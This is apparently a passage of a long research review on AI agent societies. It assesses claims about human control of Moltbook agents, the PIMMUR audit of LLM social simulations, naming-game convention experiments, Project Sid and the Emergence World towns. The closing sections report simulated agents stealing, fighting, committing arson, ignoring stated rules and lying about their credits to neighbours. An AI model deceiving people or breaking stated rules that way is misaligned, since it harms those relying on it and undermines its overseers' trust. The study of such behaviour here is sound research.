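The two sets of numbers are compatible. One covers six hours and the other about three days, and for the second Li calculated the coefficients within three-day windows, which excludes the gap left by the shutdown. The imaginary agent above would be irregular over its whole record but perfectly regular from February 3 to 6. But the explanations contradict each other on whether owners had to reconnect their heartbeat agents by hand. If Moltbook did reset every token, they had to, and an agent's return shows only that its owner logged in once. The owner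 may then have dictated every post or left the agent to run on its own.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The Methods section says it lasted from January 31 at 17:35 to February 3 at 13:25, nearly 68 hours. Starting on February 1 instead would make it about 44 hours, so the date may be a mistake. Either way, there should be no posts or comments from February 2. Yet Li's data include 101 comments from that day by just four accounts, and Lewis quotes a post by S1nth with the same date. Apparently some agents could still post, or else the dates are wrong.

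Li's conclusion could still be true, since owners who liked to direct their agents may have come back first. Li could test this by scoring the agents only on their posts from before the shutdown, then checking which ones returned soonest.

### Where the famous themes began

Li also traced six of Moltbook's best-known themes to the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, then examined the posting times of the agent that wrote it. Li then compared how common each theme was before the breach and after the restart, assuming that themes people had to keep pushing would fade once they had to reconnect their agents.

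| Theme | First appearance | First author's coefficient | Share before ÷ share after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | January 28 | above 1.0 | 2.5 | human |
| Cryptocurrency | January 29 | above 1.0 | 2.5 | human |
| Crustafarianism | January 29 | above 1.0 | 2.9 | human |
| Hostility to humans | January 30 | 0.88 | 7.2 | human |
| "My human" | not given | unknown | 3.9 | platform's suggestion |
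| Secret languages | not given | unknown | 1.6 | mixed |

Li relies heavily on the fact that no theme began with a clearly regular agent, but could classify the first author for only four of the six themes. Since 15.3 percent of classified agents are regular, four agents picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). All four themes also began before the shutdown, so a first author that kept posting afterwards would have the long gap in its record.

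A fall in a theme's share is no better as a sign of human prompting. The share of posts about "my human" fell by a factor of nearly four, more steeply than the shares for consciousness, cryptocurrency or Crustafarianism. Li attributes the "my human" theme to Moltbook's instructions, which invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. If a theme that came from the platform's instructions can fall that much, a fall by a factor of 2.5 doesn't show that people were prompting the other themes. The first version of Li's paper classified hostility to humans as mixed. Li reclassified it as human after adding a rule that any theme whose share more than halved was probably human.

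A theme's share can also shrink because other themes grow. When Li extended the data by five days, the number of posts and comments matching the consciousness keywords rose from 9,955 to 14,783. The added days averaged about 970 matches a day, compared with about 1,000 a day in the first ten days. Agents seem to have kept writing about consciousness at much the same rate while promotional and technical posts increased.

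The post that Li identifies as the start of the consciousness theme discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and suspects that a human carefully composed it. But language models are trained, and they can easily write an essay comparing error correction across three fields. Lewis cites what is almost certainly the same post, by an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was running the account by then. That doesn't prove the earlier post was unprompted. In another comment, Dominus wrote that its owner tells it to "figure it out" when it asks for direction, but its own statement is the only evidence for this.

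For secret languages, looking up who owned the account was more informative than timing. Li couldn't determine the first author from timing, but Harlan Stewart had already traced the viral proposal for a language to an app marketer's bot by checking the account's ownership. Ownership doesn't show who typed the post either, but it does supply a motive, which we need to know when asking whether an owner set up an agent to produce posts of that kind.

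Li also claims that human influence fades as agents reply to one another. In threads started by irregular agents, the opening post averaged 119 words, the replies 65, and the replies to those replies 16. For regular agents the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Li fits a curve to each and reports that human influence has a half-life of 0.58 replies. But these averages measure only the length of the text. A three-word reply can be completely influenced by the post above it, and people on forums also write shorter replies than posts.

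### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The best evidence of human control in Li's study comes from four accounts and doesn't depend on the coefficient. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, which is 32.4 percent of all those Li collected up to February 5 but only about 3 percent of the 3.86 million that agents posted over the full fourteen days. Of the four accounts' comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8 percent were posted on February 5. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, as if a program were working through a list and posting from each account in turn.

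Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. The timing makes that likely, but Li also reports that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and a single operator would probably have reused material. Whether there was one operator or several, it's hard to believe that four independent agents each decided to flood the forum on the same day.

This seems inconsistent with the rest of the study. Li takes machine-like intervals between an agent's posts as a sign that no person is interfering, but takes machine-like precision in these four accounts' comments as a sign that a person is in charge. The second reading is right for these four accounts, and it could just as well be right for some of the 15.3 percent.

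### Evidence from style

If we can't tell from a post's timing who chose its words, we might be able to tell from the words. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and finds that words expressing emotion make up 4.3 percent of the average Moltbook post and 7.6 percent of the average Reddit post. For comments, the figures are 5.4 and 7.7 percent.

The averages clearly differ, but the differences are of little use for judging a single post. The study also reports the largest gap between the two distributions, which is 0.42 for posts and 0.20 for comments. If we mixed equal numbers of posts from the two sites and sorted them by site using a single cut-off for emotional words, we would get at most 71 percent right. For comments we would get at most 60 percent, and guessing would get 50 percent for either. Combining many features would do better, but identifying the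 site would not tell us whether an agent was following its owner's orders, since agents that do so also post on Moltbook.

A person can also write a draft and have a model improve it. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that text generated by a model differs consistently from human writing, across eight models and five kinds of text, mainly in how varied its vocabulary is and how predictable its wording is. Text that a model has only edited is much harder to distinguish from human writing.

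This could help identify posts that people wrote themselves, whether or not a model edited them, but it doesn't help test the puppet claim, which is about posts that models did write. If a model writes a manifesto against humanity, the manifesto will be in the model's style whether or not its owner asked for it.

A different approach is to look for the owner's style in the agent's posts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared agents with their human owners on 18 features of style. Owners who use more capital letters tend to have agents that do too, with a correlation of 0.174. The correlation was 0.139 for text length and 0.096 for how often they ask questions. These results are statistically solid because the comparisons involved thousands of pairs, but the correlations are tiny. Even 0.174 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in how agents rank on capital letters.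 A habit could also pass from owner to agent in several ways. The owner may have written the persona file, chatted with the agent until its memory filled with the owner's phrases, or typed some of the posts.

Feng and colleagues tested the persona's influence more directly. They measured how similar each agent's posts were to its stated persona, then shuffled the posts among agents and measured again. They set a threshold that only 5 percent of the shuffled posts passed. When matched with the agents that wrote them, 5.8 percent of posts and 11 percent of comments passed. An agent's stated persona therefore predicted its posts barely better than a randomly chosen agent's persona would.

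The poor match between personas and posts may not count against the view that owners determine what their agents post about, because the personas in public datasets are probably profile descriptions, not the private files that go into the prompt. An owner can describe an agent as a friendly helper on its profile and tell it in the file to sell tokens. The poor match could also come from live prompts, the threads the agents were answering, or the habits of the underlying model. We can't tell from the similarity scores which of these explanations is right.

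### What a log of prompts would show

The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, so it was probably automated. But the study, which relies on public data, notes that nobody checked whether the accounts were non-human, and it limits its findings to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

To learn more, researchers would need the agents' logs. For example, the post that opened the Church of Molt on January 29 announced that 63 seats for prophets were left. Li thinks the absurd humour and the exact number point to a human author, but a model could easily have come up with both. A full log of that run would show whether it began with the timer, a mention by another agent, or a message from the owner. It would also contain everything the model read before writing, including the persona file,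 the memory notes, Moltbook's instructions and the threads it had just opened. Researchers could then see whether the owner had written "start a religion" an hour earlier, or whether the phrase came from a stranger's comment.

With a log, researchers could also test the effect of removing a line from the persona file. Suppose the file said that the agent loves founding things. They could run the model 100 times on the logged text and 100 times on the same text without that line. If the agent founded a religion in 60 of the first set and 2 of the second, the line would explain most of the difference. If the two counts were about the same, the line would be a poor explanation. The test would require the exact model the agent ran on, though, and companies eventually withdraw their models.

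Logs are also imperfect evidence. An OpenClaw agent's records are stored on its owner's computer, where the owner can edit or delete them, and they may include the owner's private email. The company that supplies the model receives the text of each prompt but may be unable to tell which parts a person typed and which a program inserted. Moltbook receives only the finished post. A record would be trustworthy only if the program that runs the agent noted what triggered each run and sent that information, at the time of the run, to someone other than the owner.

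A person could still write a post elsewhere and paste it in, and no log would include the model's training. Even a complete log would not be enough to settle whether a goal from the persona file had become the agent's own, because people could disagree about that without disputing anything in the log.

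## Whether group behaviour comes from interaction or from prompts and training

A log might show why one agent wrote a post, but often not why a thousand agents did the same thing. The agents may have influenced one another, followed similar instructions, or repeated something their shared model learned in training. The pattern is emergent only if it arises from interaction and nobody wrote it into the agents' instructions. These causes are hard to separate on a public forum because nobody can rerun the forum with one of them removed. Researchers who build a simulated society can do this, since they write the prompts and decide which agents meet.

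### An audit of 576 simulations

Few researchers have taken enough care over this, according to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026). In its September 2026 version, this audit covers 576 studies, reported in 350 papers, that use groups of language-model agents to study human social behaviour. It checks each study against six principles, whose initials give the audit its name:

1. Profile: the agents have different backgrounds, values or personalities.
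2. Interaction: they respond to what other agents do, not to figures that the researcher supplies.
3. Memory: they keep and update some internal state from round to round.
4. Minimal control: the prompt contains what the simulation needs to run and doesn't push the agents towards the expected result.
5. Unawareness: the agents don't know what the experiment is testing.
6. Realism: the researchers compare the outcome with data about real people, not only with a mathematical model.

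Most studies met the profile, interaction and memory principles. Only 46.7 percent met the control principle, 37.7 percent met the awareness principle and 36.1 percent met the realism principle. Overall, 91.1 percent of the studies broke at least one principle.

To check for awareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. They recognised classic economic games most easily. They were right about a quarter of the time for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Moltbook, but the audit includes only ten such studies.

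An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8 percent, and *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two rates come from different sets of studies. Giving old and new models the same prompts would show how much of the rise is due to the models.

The same six models also judged whether each prompt steered the agents towards the result, and they flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts. The audit's abstract describes these prompts as having fixed the outcome in advance, which is too strong. A model's opinion that a line is unnecessary doesn't show what would have happened without it. Finding that out requires deleting the line and running the simulation again. The judges also disagreed a lot, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72 percent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagging 27 percent.

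### Five experiments, repeated

The auditors did this for five published experiments. They chose experiments with complete code and at least one visible flaw, so the results may not be typical of the other studies.

Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated the spread of fake news with a prompt that told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. With that instruction, 56 percent of agents believed the false story at the end, compared with 33 percent without it. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap was still 16 points. The instruction therefore caused much of the belief in the story, but not all of it.

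Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested whether trios of agents follow balance theory, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. The original prompts told every agent who liked whom. When the auditors repeated the study, they gave agents distinct personalities and had them work out the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced trios fell from 61 to 34 percent. The original agents often cited the theory in their reasoning, while in the repeat, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both. Some of the fall could be measurement error, because the auditors also replaced a plain positive or negative answer with a sentence whose tone was classified by a program. When they introduced their changes step by step, interaction alone made almost no difference.

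In the third experiment, by Liu and colleagues (2025), a message passed along a chain of 15 agents, as in the game of telephone. Each agent was prompted to relay the message as accurately as possible, and the meaning survived well. When the auditors dropped that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. They found no significant difference between these chains and chains of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (P = 0.079), but that is weak evidence that the two were alike.

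Cho and colleagues (2025) tested for herd behaviour by telling an agent how many others chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. These numbers were simply written into the prompt, and no other agents took part. When auditors replaced the numbers with a short discussion, the herd effect shrank, and in some settings vanished. The peers in that discussion still weren't free to disagree, because the auditors had told them which answer to favour.

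The fifth result held up. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had added agents to a network one at a time and let each choose up to three friends from a list showing how many friends everyone already had. A few agents became far more popular than the rest. When the auditors hid the counts and had each newcomer chat with every existing member instead, the network had much the same shape. The cause may have changed, though, since newcomers chose agents whose personalities they liked, without knowing who was popular.

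*The PIMMUR Principles* describes the reported effects as often vanishing or reversing, but in the fake-news and balance experiments they only fell by about two fifths.

### How far the audit applies to agents themselves

The audit concerns studies that use agents to learn about people, and it explicitly exempts those that test only whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. If agents stay friends with two others who are enemies of each other, that is poor evidence for balance theory in people, but it is still how the agents behaved. The realism principle has no bearing on autonomy, because an agent society could govern itself and be nothing like ours. Studies violate this principle more often than any other, so the 91.1 percent figure overstates the problem for claims about agents.

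The principle on control applies in full, whether or not anyone compares the agents with people. If agents believe a story because their prompt tells them to be biased, they are following an instruction.

Awareness is harder to judge. An agent that recognises a game and plays it by the textbook isn't a good model of an ordinary person, but it is still making choices. Carter and Irons reported in 1991 that economics students came closer than other students to the textbook outcome in a bargaining game, and those students were making choices too. To decide whether a group's pattern is emergent, we need to know whether it would have appeared if the members had never affected one another. The longest argument about this concerns a very simple game.

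### The naming game

The naming game is a relative of Steels's Talking Heads experiment, without the cameras and shapes. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents that all used the same language model:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in a freshly shuffled order and a record of its own last five games.
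3. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

The prompt doesn't mention a wider group, and no agent gets a reward for group-wide agreement. Two agents that pick at random will match one time in ten. Yet with each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents also did so.

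Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents had no preference, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically even. By its third game it picked M 56.3 percent of the time, because the model didn't treat the two letters alike once it had some history. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, switched to its latest partner's letter, M, 85 percent of the time. When the letters were reversed, it switched to Q only 45 percent of the time. This difference gives M more successes, and M spreads because agents repeat what succeeded.

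They also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an agreement. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 percent.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the simulation's code limits an agent to the matched name after a success, which makes later matches on that name trivial. The second, which they consider more serious, is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game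 and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents could therefore be reproducing a known result, and the outcome would look the same as if they had worked it out together. Replacing the letters with strange symbols wouldn't rule this out, since the payoffs still show what kind of game it is.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that it can't explain how pairs that first agree on different letters all end up with the same one. To address the second objection, they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. A model that believes this should keep its first successful letter permanently, which in a large group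 would leave different agents stuck on different letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point to the minorities that overturned an agreement, to Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned one without such a minority, and to the collective bias.

The argument about sticking with a letter is weaker than it looks, because the agents didn't stick with one permanently. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 repeated a letter after 99.4 percent of successes and changed it after 97.3 percent of failures. A model could have learned both habits from training text about coordination games, and a group of agents with both habits could well converge on one letter. The same habits might explain why a large enough minority wins, since agents that keep failing to match will keep changing letters.

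The collective bias is much harder to explain as recall, because the agents couldn't have learned from a textbook that M is better than Q, and the favoured letter differs between models. Training may have supplied the agents' habits, but they needed to interact to settle on a shared letter. The convention is therefore emergent, but that doesn't make the group self-governing, because the researchers decided to award 100 points for matching.

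*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, shows how closely the two causes can be linked. The team recorded how a model responds to every possible memory in a two-word game, then simulated large groups from this table of responses without calling the model again. When the words were "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. Chance mattered less as groups grew. For one pair of words, the favoured word won 63 percent of runs in the smallest group shown and every run in the largest.

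In a large enough group, the winning convention follows from a single model's table of responses, although nobody could predict it from an agent's first choice. The convention arises through interaction, but training largely determines which one wins.

### Predictions that differ

Recall and interaction should lead to different results if we change the game. Agents that merely share a preference for one name would agree without meeting, and they would agree less if something disturbed that preference. Agents acting out the published result would keep matching even if the game rewarded mismatches. If interaction produces the agreement, it should take time and depend on what the agents remember of their partners. Chance complicates this test because a few lucky early matches can decide the winner in a small group. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether a group's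 consensus reflects reasoning, bias or random sampling.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested some of these predictions on twelve open models. In the naming game, the agents at first seemed to agree without negotiating, because they all saw the ten names in the same order and favoured the same ones. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, groups in seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups in the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Much of the earlier coordination had therefore come from the shared order, and without it the agents had to coordinate through play. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their letters from the start, so their result doesn't depend on a shared order.

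Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. In the new version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so rejecting any smaller offer earns more than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained to reason, put its cut-off where the payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a cut-off. Whether agents respond to their situation therefore depends a good deal on the model. These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may do better.

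Another approach is to set a task whose answer the models cannot have seen in training. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had to invent words for five unfamiliar objects. They started with many competing words and agreed on one for each object within 200 rounds. The models could not have recalled those particular words, but they could have known that naming games usually end in agreement.

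### Villages and priests in Minecraft

Group behaviour in larger simulated societies usually has several causes at once. In *Project Sid* (2024), an early example, Altera put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft and reported that they developed jobs, laws and a religion.

In Altera's experiment on jobs, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in a village. All had the same written goal, to survive together and build an efficient village. Every few seconds, each agent set a new aim, based partly on what it thought the others were doing. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept to them. When Altera removed the part of the program that let agents model one another, the roles became alike and didn't last.

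Altera then changed only the shared goal. Groups aiming to create a martial society included scouts and strategists, and those with an artistic goal included curators and collectors. The goal influenced which jobs existed, while agents' awareness of each other led them to take different ones. People chose the kind of village but did not assign jobs to individual agents.

People played a larger part in the religion. Altera placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, among 500 agents and gave them a strong wish to convert others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one, so even an agent that rejected the religion could be counted. The experiment shows that words spread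 through interaction between agents. It is weak evidence that the agents adopted a religion, and it can't show that they would found one.

In a third experiment, 25 agents lived under a written law that set a 20 percent tax on their goods, and they paid about that much. Altera added three agents that campaigned against taxes. The others voted to lower the rate, and payments fell to 9 percent. When Altera kept the law fixed despite the agents' feedback, payments stayed the same. The campaigners' views came from people, the votes came from the agents' exchanges, and the law changed what the agents paid.

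Altera acknowledges that its agents can't show how democracy or money might arise from nothing, since their models were trained on human writing about both. The same would be true of any population of agents built on today's language models.

### What the surroundings contribute

A pattern can also come from the way a simulation is set up. In the position paper *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (March 2026), Li and Tao argue that researchers can't simulate a society just by connecting human-like agents. One reason is that an agent can sound like a voter or a patient without deciding as one would. Another is that people's behaviour depends heavily on rules, prices, enforcement and what they get to see, as well as on what they say to one another.

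Li and Tao also find that researchers often judge a simulation by a few convincing transcripts, and leave unclear who acts when and who knows what at the start. If every agent's prompt includes news of a new law, the simulation skips how people hear about laws. Smallville avoided this because only Isabella knew about the party at first.

Li and Tao recommend specifying separately what each agent can see, which agents act at each step and how the surroundings change, then varying these one at a time. Some researchers worry that this would reduce the agents to narrators of fixed rules. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in prompts and program code.

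The paper is about simulating people, but its point about surroundings also applies to agents. If Moltbook's feed showed the same popular post to 10,000 agents, they might all write about it without reading one another's replies. The ranking system would then have caused most of what looked like a craze.

### Five tests for emergence

These experiments suggest five changes that researchers can make to a simulation before calling a pattern emergent.

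| Change | If the pattern disappears | If the pattern stays |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reword the instruction | It depended on that instruction or its wording | It has another source, such as training or interaction |
| Disguise the scenario or reverse its payoffs | The agents were probably repeating a familiar result | A disguise may have failed; after a reversal, agents are ignoring the payoffs |
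| Swap the model | It depended on one model's training | The set-up produces it, or the models share a habit |
| Cut communication | It needed the agents to affect one another | Agents produce it separately |
| Run one agent alone with equal resources | The group adds something | The group isn't needed |

Researchers need to test both removing an instruction and rewording it, because the two tests measure different things. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave agents the same persona as prose, as a list or as a table, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. If layout alone can have this effect, a change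 in behaviour after a sentence is deleted may have little to do with the sentence's meaning. Researchers can guard against this problem by comparing several wordings with and without the sentence, as the PIMMUR auditors did for fake news.

Disguising an experiment so that a model doesn't recognise it takes more than changing names, as Barrie and Törnberg point out, and reversing the payoffs is usually more informative. These checks matter most for famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) discusses Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people often gave a wrong answer after hearing others give it. A model that does the same may be yielding to its peers or repeating Asch's published results.

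Swapping the model, as Emergence World did, can show that a pattern depends on training. The swap is less useful when the pattern survives, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If several models all invent a religion, it may be because they were trained on the same stories.

Cutting communication is the most direct test of interaction, but it also shortens the prompt, which can change behaviour by itself. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) controls for this by giving some agents no messages and others irrelevant Wikipedia text in place of their neighbours' messages. If the Wikipedia text has the same effect as the messages, the agents are reacting to extra text rather than to one another.

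A fair comparison between a group and a single agent has to give the single agent as many attempts as the group gets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of agents that solve problems together. The group beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time. Taking the most common of the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7 percent. The group helped there only by supplying more answers, and the discussion made the result worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information when all the agents start with the same evidence. Messages can still prompt further thinking, and they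 can contribute more when each agent knows something different.

For a religion or a convention, the right comparison is between what connected agents do and what separate agents do, and accuracy is the wrong measure. If 100 agents that never interact each invent a lobster religion when someone tells them to be creative, then interaction isn't needed to explain why many agents on a forum follow one.

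Researchers can also look for emergence in the data from a single experiment. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. The agents couldn't talk and learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. If all of them respond by raising their guesses, the group overshoots, so they do better by taking different roles. One of Riedl's measures is:

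emergence score = I(group error now; next group error) − the sum over agents of I(that agent's guess now; next group error)

Here I(a; b) is the amount of information that a gives about b. A positive score means that the group's total gives more information about what happens next than we get by adding up the information from each guess separately. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to rule out patterns that would appear without coordination.

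Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose as a general condition that a group's behaviour is emergent only if its members jointly carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. This makes claims of emergence testable when the outcome can be measured, as in a guessing game, but a forum mostly lacks such an outcome. The test also doesn't show where the agents' habits came from.

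Riedl's experiment complicates the test of removing an instruction. The groups showed signs of emergence under every prompt, but they formed stable, complementary roles aimed at the target only when the prompt gave them personas and told them to think about what the others might do. The prompt didn't assign who should guess high and who should guess low; the agents settled that through the game. An instruction can make interaction possible without dictating its result. To tell whether it did one or the other, researchers have to remove the instruction and the interaction separately. If the pattern needs both, as the jobs in Altera's villages seem to have done, people and agents both contributed to it.

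## What long-running agent worlds show about scarcity, rules and human direction

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours at most and gave the agents one thing to do. Other researchers have left populations running for weeks in worlds with shortages, laws and difficult neighbours. The people who build such a world always shape what happens in it, either by telling the agents what to do or by giving them problems to solve. If a prompt tells an agent to make idleness expensive and the agent proposes a tax on idleness, the proposal comes more or less straight from the prompt. When food runs short, the agents have to come up with a response themselves, which is better evidence that they do more than act out what people wrote.

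### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, that the startup Emergence AI ran for 15 days in spring 2026. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All the towns had the same rules and ten roles, more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools.

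Each agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and it died if the level reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent started with three. Agents earned more by presenting their achievements at regular meetings, where they voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them.

Agents could propose laws, new tools, new residents or removing a resident, and a proposal passed if 70 percent of the agents supported it. An administrator, a language model that Emergence AI ran behind the scenes, then carried out the decision. It could change some of the simulation's settings, so these agents had more say over their rules than Moltbook's did. One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to *Emergence World*, the company's own account, Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act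 of agency that preserves coherence".

The towns also received New York's weather and live news on identical schedules, so some events came from outside the simulation. Akkil and colleagues don't attribute any of the differences between the towns to these events.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok | 0 (after about four days) | 183 | few proposals |
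| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | most votes of any town, around 55% in favour |

Grok's agents all died, probably because they failed to keep themselves supplied, though the fighting may have made that harder. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) puts Grok's crimes and extinction side by side in its headline, as if the violence had killed the agents, but agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote. Gemini's agents committed about 46 crimes a day, almost the same rate as Grok's, and all ten survived. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly fought at all, and they also ran out of energy.

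### Enforced rules and stated rules

The program enforced some of the town's rules. An agent could recharge only at home and steal only when close to its victim, whatever it wrote. The bans on theft, violence and arson appeared only in the prompt and the tool descriptions, so the tools still worked for an agent that ignored them.

We learn little about an agent when it obeys an enforced rule, because it has no alternative. We learn more from rules that are only stated, which agents followed selectively. Claude's agents, in the most law-abiding town, never used the criminal tools. But they voted in favour 98 percent of the time, even though the same prompt told them to weigh proposals critically and not to vote for everything. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted, although the town's constitution made voting a duty.

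Claude's agents may have agreed less than the 98 percent suggests. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal needed only six more votes to pass. The town recorded an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed as soon as a proposal passed, up to three opponents might never have voted.

Claude's agents added 32 articles to their constitution, but these were stated rules too, and Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone obeyed them. A vote had a reliable effect only if the administrator acted on it. In the mixed town, the agents approved a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and two survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Akkil and colleagues later list Lux as a case of misinformation because an agent had described a resident who didn't exist, though that agent may just have believed the town's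 records.

### What the roles and tools suggested

Akkil and colleagues write that Claude's agents "spontaneously" passed a dozen measures on the first day. The role descriptions, which they publish in full, make this look less spontaneous. One of the first measures was a tax on inaction, proposed by Flora, the resource strategist. Flora's role description included instructions to push for taxes and penalties, and the line "The economy should punish inaction". Another measure required public research claims to be testable, but the founding constitution, which the company wrote, already required proof for any claim of discovery or progress.

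The violence in Grok's town also matched the agents' instructions. The first fight in the published log was between Blackbox, whose role description included "Take what you can", and Anchor. Anchor's title was conflict mediator, but its instructions were to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation, and to treat complacency as the enemy. When Blackbox punched it, Anchor punched back and said it was punching the complacency out.

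The company also gave agents the means to commit violence and arson, and some encouragement to do so. Agents had to maintain a level called Influence. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which is closer to telling them how to play a role than to prohibiting arson.

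The encouraging lines don't explain why the towns differed, because Claude's agents read the same lines and burned nothing down. The company made arson possible but didn't choose which towns it would happen in. Since only the model changed, the differences most likely come from training. The agents' roles also predict rule-breaking poorly. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor, Flora and Mira. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences that Akkil and colleagues count there, while Anchor, which was told to pick fights, committed three. The lines probably made crime look like part of the performance, and some models were more willing than others to go along with it. Running the towns again with the same tools but without those lines would show how much they mattered.

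The agents' most admirable behaviour also came partly from their prompts. Lovely, a Claude agent in the mixed town, analysed 2,110 logged actions, published four predictions to be scored later, and placed 47 bricks in a monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present this as self-organised. But Lovely's role was to be the city's memory and to create rituals, and every agent's prompt described scientific exploration as the town's richest calling. These instructions explain the kind of project Lovely took on, although nobody had planned the deaths that the monument commemorated.

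### Lying about money

Scarcity seems to have led agents to lie about their credits, though none of the roles called for it. They told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, when their prompts showed that they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against each town's ledger and confirmed 18 of this kind in Claude's town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's.

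Akkil and colleagues conclude that a town with no crime can still be the least honest. The comparison is unfair to Claude, though, because Grok's agents had only about four days to lie, and both towns averaged roughly one confirmed lie a day. The researchers also counted a lie told to five neighbours as five lies, so there were fewer separate episodes than the totals suggest.

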